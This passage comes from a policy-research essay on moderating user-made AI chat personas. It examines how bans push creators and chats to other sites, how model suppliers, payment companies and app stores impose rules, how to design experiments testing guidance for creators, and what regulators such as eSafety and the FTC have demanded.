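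Models can be copied to another site without their creators moving there. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, examined models that break the rules of the main sharing sites. On 24 April 2025, the day after an earlier tightening of Civitai's rules, many of them appeared on CivArchive, which copies entries from other sites and publishes no content policy. Yet the number of new rule-breaking models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

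A few enthusiasts can do most of the archiving. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to only 424 accounts. Four creators resisted archiving by filling their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, so that they could trace unauthorised copies and strict platforms might remove those copies.

Personas are even easier to copy, so a platform that bans a creator should expect some of their personas to survive without the creator's help. Advance notice makes this more likely. Civitai's users started organising their archive when the site first signalled changes, and sped up when it announced the ban. A platform could instead hide the affected personas on the day it announces a new rule and let creators keep lawful text for themselves.

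Closing a whole site may not reduce the supply. MrDeepfakes, a site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared sections for such images on three other sites with those sites' other pornographic sections. One site had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected.

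These people supplied material, so the result is more relevant to creators than a count of visitors would be. However, activity on that site began rising before the shutdown, and the researchers did not trace anyone from MrDeepfakes.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The interim limit was two hours a day. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the site was drawing about 184 million visits a month.

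Some young people never had to leave. Blake and colleagues note that weak age checks made it easy to sign up with a false age, and that young people shared their characters on TikTok. Others felt they had lost something that helped them cope. In accounts collected in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. Some wanted the platform to block sexual material but keep emotional support and creative uses.

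Dennis Colley, who launched the smaller platform HereHaven in January 2026, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said HereHaven's core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong attracted the first 10,000 users of OpenCharacter, another smaller platform, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. It eventually had 100,000 users, who could connect it to models without safety training.

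These platforms often had minimal checks, and many asked users only to tick a box to prove their age. One popular persona the Bureau found was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". On AICHIKI, another small platform, the developer and his wife read flagged content themselves. Seewa AI, which had nearly 400 users, promised that chats were encrypted, but its developer could read all of them. Young people who moved to such a site could lose privacy as well as protection from harmful replies.

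The numbers are not evidence that most of Character.AI's young users went to these sites. Even if all 100,000 OpenCharacter users had been American minors from Character.AI, they would equal about 5% of its roughly two million minors' accounts. But there are dozens of similar sites, and some teenagers may have joined larger platforms that allow explicit content.

This evidence is mostly about people who chat. No published study has followed creators who left Character.AI or counted the personas they took with them. Many of the teenagers who left were probably creators too, since over half of the users in Blake and colleagues' sample made their own personas.

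Rivals try to recruit creators. In June 2026, JanitorAI introduced its first paid subscription. Within days, the competing service Nastia published *Janitor AI Paywall Hits* (2026), which claimed that JanitorAI creators were seeing their personas disappear and offered an "uncensored" alternative. The advertisement shows that rivals can use any unpopular change, even a price, to try to recruit creators, though it isn't evidence that anyone moved.

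### When a ban makes things worse

A ban reduces total harm if fewer chats outweigh any increase in harm per chat. If s is the share of chats that moves elsewhere and m is how harmful each of those chats is compared with before, then:

Harm after the ban ÷ harm before = s × m

Suppose a platform bans a kind of persona, and 40% of the chats with it move to a site where each does 1.5 times as much harm, while the rest stop. Total harm is then 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, of what it was before, a fall of 40%. With 40% of chats moving, the ban would increase total harm only if each chat on the new site did more than 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, times as much harm.

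| Share of chats that moves | Change in total harm if m is 1.5 | Multiplier above which the ban backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −70% | 5 |
| 40% | −40% | 2.5 |
| 80% | +20% | 1.25 |

The figures for r/The_Donald give 0.45 × 1.42, or about 0.64, which would mean 36% fewer toxic posts. For r/Incels, where toxicity did not change significantly, the fall would be about 73%. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* leaves open whether halving the number of posts is an improvement if each user becomes 10% more toxic. The formula gives a 45% fall, but it assumes that harm rises in proportion to toxicity, and one plan for an attack could do more harm than thousands of insults.

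The formula also leaves out newcomers. If the rival site's new personas attracted people who would otherwise never have seen them, adding 200 chats a week, total harm would be 600 × 1.5, or 900. The ban would then reduce harm by only 10%, and it would increase harm if m exceeded 1.67.

Nobody knows the values of s or m for persona creators, but the formula helps with choosing between rules. Banning a type of dark fiction that many adults enjoy could send a large share of its readers to less careful sites, for a small gain at best, so a label might work better. Some bans don't depend on the calculation. A platform can't keep sexualised depictions of children merely because another site would handle them less responsibly.

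*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* argues for banning a harmful community before it is large enough to support its own website. For example, a group that shares eating-disorder "coach" personas is easier to break up at 20 members than at 20,000.

### Companies that can bind many platforms

Creators can avoid a rule only if they have somewhere else to go. A company that supplies several platforms can impose the same rule on all of them, so a smaller share of chats moves elsewhere.

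| Company | What it can see | What it can withhold | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The persona's text and every chat sent to its model | The model | A different model, perhaps on the user's own computer |
| Payment company | The business, its transactions and its public pages | Card payments | Cryptocurrency, or a free service |
| App store | The app and what reviewers find when they try it | Easy installation on phones | A website |
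| Search engine | Public pages | Visitors who don't already know the site | Links on Reddit, Discord or TikTok |

Of the companies upstream, model suppliers see the most of a platform's activity. JanitorAI launched in June 2023 on OpenAI's models and had a million users within 17 days. In July, OpenAI sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI's policy banned erotic chat, which was much of what JanitorAI's users wanted. JanitorAI's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, decided to build his own model from an open-source one, according to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023). He trained it partly on hand-picked conversations from the platform's users.

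Some users kept using the platform by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, which cost up to 12 cents per 750 words. One told Semafor that OpenAI had already banned her once and that she would open another account if it happened again. OpenAI had stopped serving the platform, but it now had to find these users one at a time. Once JanitorAI had its own model, OpenAI could also no longer influence how the platform's personas behaved. A supplier's ban can therefore shift chats to a different model while the creators stay on the platform.

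The maker of a downloadable model can also put pressure on a platform. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its image models from 31 July 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site looked for solutions until the deadline and then withdrew Stability's core models from its image generator. The ban was much harder to enforce against people who had copies on their own computers.

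### Pressure through payments

A business that sells subscriptions needs payment companies, though these companies can't read its chats. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse service to sellers of deepfake tools, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts.

Civitai, for example, came under increasing pressure of this kind in 2025. In April, it stopped creators from earning money on content about real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) then announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, however innocent the content, because this was "a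 requirement" for further talks with specialist payment companies.

Many creators took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Within about two months, this kind of pressure had affected creators on both platforms, more than either platform could have reached through its own rules.

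Payment companies' influence has clear limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review research in which sites turned to cryptocurrency, obscure advertising networks or sales elsewhere after losing payment services. Payment companies also have little influence over a free library of persona files whose creators earn nothing.

### App stores and search engines

There is less evidence about app stores. 404 Media attributed Character.AI's strictness about sexual chat partly to its investors and its presence in mobile app stores. A platform that works in a browser can operate without an app store, although it may attract fewer casual users.

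Nobody has measured what happens when a search engine hides a persona platform. The nearest evidence comes from Reddit's "quarantine", which removes a forum from Reddit's own search results and warns anyone who opens it. Ahmed cites research showing that quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but changed existing members' behaviour little. Hiding a persona site from search might similarly protect people who would have found it by accident but have little effect on its regular users.

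### Rules that creators can't see or challenge

Creators are usually not customers of these companies, so they have nobody to ask for an explanation or an appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the platform, but not the card company behind it, to explain removals.

In July 2025, itch.io, a site where amateurs publish games, hid all adult work from its search and browse pages. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for the sudden change and said payment companies had been examining the site's content. A campaign that began over one game, which itch.io had banned in April, had drawn their attention. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, a teacher of game design said the change also hid games that dealt with difficult subjects but weren't sexual.

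Technical suppliers can also impose broad restrictions with little warning. When OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, added its own filter, a Civitai community manager learned of it a few hours before telling users. The manager expected the filter to block "perfectly safe images", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

The objection is weaker when the supplier has a published rule. OpenAI's ban on erotic chat was public, so JanitorAI could have known it might lose access to the model it was building on. Outside pressure can also protect people whom a platform has ignored. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that Civitai had run a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Those celebrities had no vote on Civitai's policy.

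These companies could keep most of the benefit by publishing their rules, identifying the content that breaks them and letting platforms contest a decision before losing service. Platforms can help by removing only the content the outside rule covers and telling creators where the rule came from.

A platform that blames a payment company for a rule should publish what the company asked for, or at least summarise it, so that creators can check the explanation. The former volunteer moderator said the developers had justified their ban on explicit images as necessary for accepting payments. Almost a year later, the platform still had no subscriptions.

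## Testing whether a measure changes what creators make

No published experiment has tested a rule, warning, sanction, badge or payment on persona creators. The closest precedents involve other amateurs, such as the Reddit users who saw guidance while drafting posts. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes another such experiment, on a video platform. For a week in August 2021, the platform offered its least active creators rewards for uploading, at one of four randomly assigned levels. The platform wanted more videos, so we can infer little from the experiment about rule-breaking, but it shows that a platform can run randomised tests on occasional creators. A character-chat platform could test warnings this way, provided it first decides what would count as success.

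### Five outcomes

| Outcome | How to calculate it | Why it isn't enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| New personas in breach | Share of a random sample of new personas that break a rule | Counts a persona with three chats the same as one with three million |
| Chats with those personas | Share of chats with new personas, in their first 30 days, that go to rule-breaking ones | A few very popular personas can decide the result |
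| Repeat breaches | Share of creators who break a rule again within 90 days of a notice | Falls if creators simply leave |
| Lawful personas wrongly removed | Share of rule-abiding personas that the platform removes | Is zero if the platform removes nothing |
| Creators who stop publishing | Share who publish nothing in the 90 days after the measure starts | Many creators stop after one or two personas anyway |

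Successful appeals are a poor measure of wrongful removals, because many creators never appeal. A platform should instead mix removed personas with ones still on the site and have reviewers judge them all without knowing which are which.

The share of chats is closest to what readers experience, but it is the hardest outcome to measure precisely. In Lee and Joseph's crawl, 1.6% of personas drew over 80% of interactions. At that rate, a test with 10,000 personas in each group would have about 160 very popular ones per group. If 5% of those broke a rule, the result would depend on about eight personas.

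### Why counts of removals mislead

Platforms like to report how much they have removed. Leaving wrongful removals aside, that number is:

Removals = new personas × share in breach × recall

Suppose 5,000 new personas appear each day, 5% break a rule, and moderators catch and remove 40% of those, or 100 a day. A year later, better guidance has cut the share that break a rule to 4%, and new software has raised the share of those caught to 80%. Removals rise to 160 a day, although creators are breaking the rules less often. If the platform had instead dismissed half its moderators, removals would probably have fallen, and it could have presented the drop as progress.

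Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion-chat services how many reports they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI had 3,164 confirmed reports about pornography and Chai had 504. Chub AI had no figure because its terms did not mention pornography.

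eSafety's figures list 1,527 confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation for Character.AI and 47 for Chub AI. Yet when Graphika searched five platforms earlier that year, nearly all the personas it found that sexualised minors were on Chub AI. The two sources aren't directly comparable, because eSafety's figures cover all kinds of material and Character.AI has far more users. But ranking the services by confirmed reports would make Chub AI look over 30 times safer.

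### An experiment with drafting guidance

Suppose a platform wants to know whether warnings like the one about Dr Maren, the "licensed therapist", reduce breaches. It could proceed as follows.

1. It publishes its plan in advance, naming the share of new personas in breach as the main outcome. If it tested five unrelated outcomes and the guidance did nothing, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would appear to show an effect.
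2. When a creator opens the creation form, software assigns their account at random to see either the guidance or the existing form. It assigns accounts and not drafts, because a creator who saw a warning on one draft would remember it while writing the next.
3. Everything else stays the same for both groups, including the checks that hold the most serious content for a reviewer.
4. Software saves each persona as the creator first submits it, before any moderator can act, and saves it again two weeks later in case the creator has changed it.
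5. Two reviewers judge each saved copy separately, and a third settles disagreements. They see the whole text, including the definition, but not the creator's name or group.

Reviewers are kept blind to which group each persona came from so that their hopes for the guidance can't influence their judgement. The guidance itself could reveal which group a persona came from. If it suggests the line "Is not a therapist and says so if asked", reviewers will soon recognise it. The platform can ask them at the end to guess each persona's group. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

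The analysis should include every creator who opened the form, even those who published nothing. On Reddit, guidance reduced the number of posts people submitted by 13%. Suppose it did the same here, with 5,000 creators in each group:

| | Existing form | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Personas submitted | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| In breach | 500 (5%) | 348 (4%) |
| Within the rules | 9,500 | 8,352 |

The share of personas in breach falls by a fifth, and the number of breaches falls by 30%. But creators also submit 1,148 fewer acceptable personas, which the headline figure would not show. Some platforms would accept that loss, while others might rewrite the warnings and try again.

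The platform should also run test conversations with a random few hundred personas from each group, all on the same version of the model.

### How many personas the experiment needs

Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little. The number of personas needed in each group to detect a real difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of personas in breach without guidance, and p₂ is the share in breach with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level: if the guidance does nothing, the experiment still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power: if the guidance cuts breaches from p₁ to p₂, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a fall from 5% to 4%, the formula gives about 6,700 personas per group.

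That assumes every persona comes from a different creator. If each creator contributes two, the second adds less information than the first, because someone who has broken a rule once is likelier to do so again. A correlation of 0.5 is a strong link. It means that if one of a creator's personas is in breach, the other has about a 53% chance of being in breach too, compared with 5% for personas in general. The adjustment is:

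Multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With m = 2 personas per creator and a correlation of r = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5. Each group then needs about 10,100 personas from 5,050 creators. The value of r is an assumption, which a platform could replace with an estimate from its own moderation records. A few creators with hundreds of personas would make the multiplier much larger, so reviewers should judge at most two randomly chosen personas from each creator.

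| Fall in breaches | Personas per group, one per creator | Personas per group, two per creator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 1,350 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 10,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.08% | 352,000 | 529,000 |

The last row shows why this design can't be used for the rarest and worst breaches. For those, a platform has to rely on targeted searches and on how quickly it removes what it finds.

Reviewer errors also increase the number of personas a test needs. If reviewers miss a fifth of breaches and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable personas, a true fall in the breach rate from 5% to 4% will look like a fall from 5.9% to 5.1%. Detecting that takes about 13,400 personas per group, twice as many as with perfect reviewers, even before adjusting for creators with two personas.

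The whole test is practical for a large platform. At three minutes per persona, reviewing each of the 20,200 personas twice would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly six weeks for ten people. Personas with long definitions would take longer to review.

### Creators who copy each other

The calculation assumes that guidance given to one creator doesn't affect another, but creators share templates and imitate whatever does well. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) argues that once people work out what a platform rewards, they experiment, copy each other and spread the tactics that work. The paper doesn't measure this, but its argument fits what Graphika saw among persona creators.

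Such spillover can hide a real effect. If guidance cuts creators' breach rate from 5% to 4%, but the unguided creators copy the guided ones and their rate falls to 4.6%, the experiment will show a reduction of 0.6 points instead of 1. Experiments with rankings can overstate the effect instead. If a platform promotes one group's personas, they may take readers from the other group's, and the gap between the groups will be larger than the change the platform would see if it treated everyone alike.

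One solution is to randomise whole communities, such as all the creators who write for a particular fandom, but this needs many more personas. With 1,000 personas per community and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the test needs about 11 times as many, or some 74 communities in each group. Another solution is to show the guidance to 20% of creators in some communities and 80% in others. If creators who never saw it break fewer rules in the 80% communities than in the 20% communities, the guidance is spreading.

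### When a platform can't randomise individuals

A platform can test a new system of sanctions by introducing it in stages, for example in one language a month, with the order drawn by lot. This avoids choosing at random which creators to ban for the same offence, which a platform could hardly do. Suppose the breach rate in the first language falls from 6% to 4.5%, while in the languages still waiting it falls from 6% to 5.5%, perhaps because of a change to the form that affected everyone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 1 percentage point. This estimate is sound only if the breach rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the platform can check against earlier months. It should also compare each new language with those still waiting, not with those that already have the system, because the effect may change over time.

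The length of the test also matters. MSI, a marketing research institute, summarises a study of art platforms that took a public stance for or against AI-generated work. On the platform that opposed it, creators became more active, but the increase disappeared after about two months, so a four-week test would have made it look permanent. The most popular creators also reacted most strongly, so an average across all creators can understate the effect on what readers see.

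A fixed threshold offers another comparison, like the one in the Facebook study of deleted comments. JanitorAI could compare creators just above and just below 10,000 followers, the number that can qualify them to apply for a verified badge. Not everyone above the line gets a badge, and some creators below it qualify through message counts. Suppose 30% of creators just above the line have a badge, compared with 5% just below it, and breaches are 0.5 points lower above the line. If the badge accounts for the whole difference in breaches, it lowers them by 0.5 ÷ (0.30 − 0.05), or 2 points, among creators who have a badge because they crossed the line.

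Creators who badly want the badge may buy their last few hundred followers, so those just above 10,000 may no longer resemble those just below. An unusual cluster of accounts just above 10,000 would be a warning sign. The method also doesn't measure the badge's effect on the typical creator, who has a handful of followers.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside a platform can test whether a new rule changed what creators make by crawling its public pages twice, once before the rule and once after, from the same starting points. Both crawls need to be quick, because a slow one would mix pages from the two periods. Lee and Joseph's crawl took six months and used up to ten rented computers, but they offer their data to other academics, who could use it as a baseline.

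A crawl misses private personas, hidden definitions and anything moderators removed before it ran. If a persona vanishes between crawls, researchers can't tell from the crawl data whether a moderator removed it or its creator made it private. A platform that hid every villain from search might therefore look much safer in the crawl data than it does to its existing users.

Repeated test conversations can show whether personas behave differently, but the platform may have changed its model between tests. To check for this, auditors can write a few harmless private personas, never edit them, and ask them the same questions each time. If these personas' replies change as much as those of other personas, the cause is probably the model or its filters rather than the creators.

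Auditors can also test moderation. Kieserman and colleagues followed up only one reported persona, which is too few to give a rate. Auditors could instead report 100 confirmed breaches and count how many remain after a week and after a month. They could delay reporting another 100, as long as these were minor, to see how many disappear without a report. Repeating the audit every six months would show whether the platform was improving, unless its staff learned to recognise the auditors' accounts.

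Deng and colleagues built a replica of a character-chat platform for people who chat, and asked them about their mood every five minutes. Outsiders could also run a small experiment on a similar replica, asking volunteers to write personas and showing guidance to half of them. Volunteers have no audience to win and little reason to evade a filter, so the experiment would mainly test whether well-meaning creators understand the guidance.

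Any audit depends on the platform continuing to exist. The company said in October that it would wind the platform down if no bid allowed it to continue (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The pending sale makes a shutdown less likely, but a new owner could change the model, the rules and the public pages. Researchers who want a baseline should therefore collect it now.

### What regulators have demanded and published

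Regulators can demand the information that outsiders can't collect. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, and it published a summary of their answers in March 2026. The questions concerned the protection of children, and only a few answers dealt with user-made personas:

- Chai took personas out of its public feed and default search when its software flagged them as unsuitable for children.
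- Nomi did not let users share their characters at all, and it blocked certain words to stop people creating characters that looked like minors.
- Character.AI gave under-18s a narrower set of characters.
- Chub AI said it had blocked all explicit characters in Australia from July 2025, but for some searches it displayed a message advising users to "Please use a VPN", a tool that hides a user's location.

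eSafety gives no breach rate for personas and did not check the companies' answers with tests of its own. It asked for the error rates of their safety tools, but Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai described them only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured prevalence, precision and recall. Those are the figures an outsider would most like to see, and the report does not include them.

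The staffing figures are more informative. Character.AI had 37 trust and safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors. The earlier discussion of review roughly estimated that reading every new persona before publication would have taken over 100 reviewers. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, and Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff.

eSafety presents several later changes as positive developments, including Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s and Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia. The notices may have contributed, but Character.AI was also facing American lawsuits, and eSafety's own report dates Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October, two weeks before the notices. Without a comparison, nobody can say how much the notices achieved.

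The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked more searching questions about creators. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's, to answer within 45 days. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to:

- state whether the company or a user made each character
- list the 100 most popular characters each year, by number of users and by the frequency and length of chats
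- explain how far the company, the user or both determine a character's profile and replies
- describe how it reviews, tests and approves new characters
- report what it did about each harmful reply it identified, and the results of any tests of its safety measures

Full answers to the FTC would show whether any company has already run an experiment like the one described here. The FTC has not published its findings. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years, and the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

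In the European Union, researchers can apply for a platform's internal data under the Digital Services Act. They must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that nobody had yet obtained any data.

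This right covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI is below that threshold, with about 20 million worldwide. The Commission has designated Meta's services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so researchers could try asking for data on the AI characters that users made for Instagram. Nobody appears to have tested whether the right extends to those characters.

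Roblox offers a more certain route. The Commission designated Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and all three must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Researchers could then request records from before and after Roblox shortened its questionnaire for creators, and check whether creators now mislabel their games more often.
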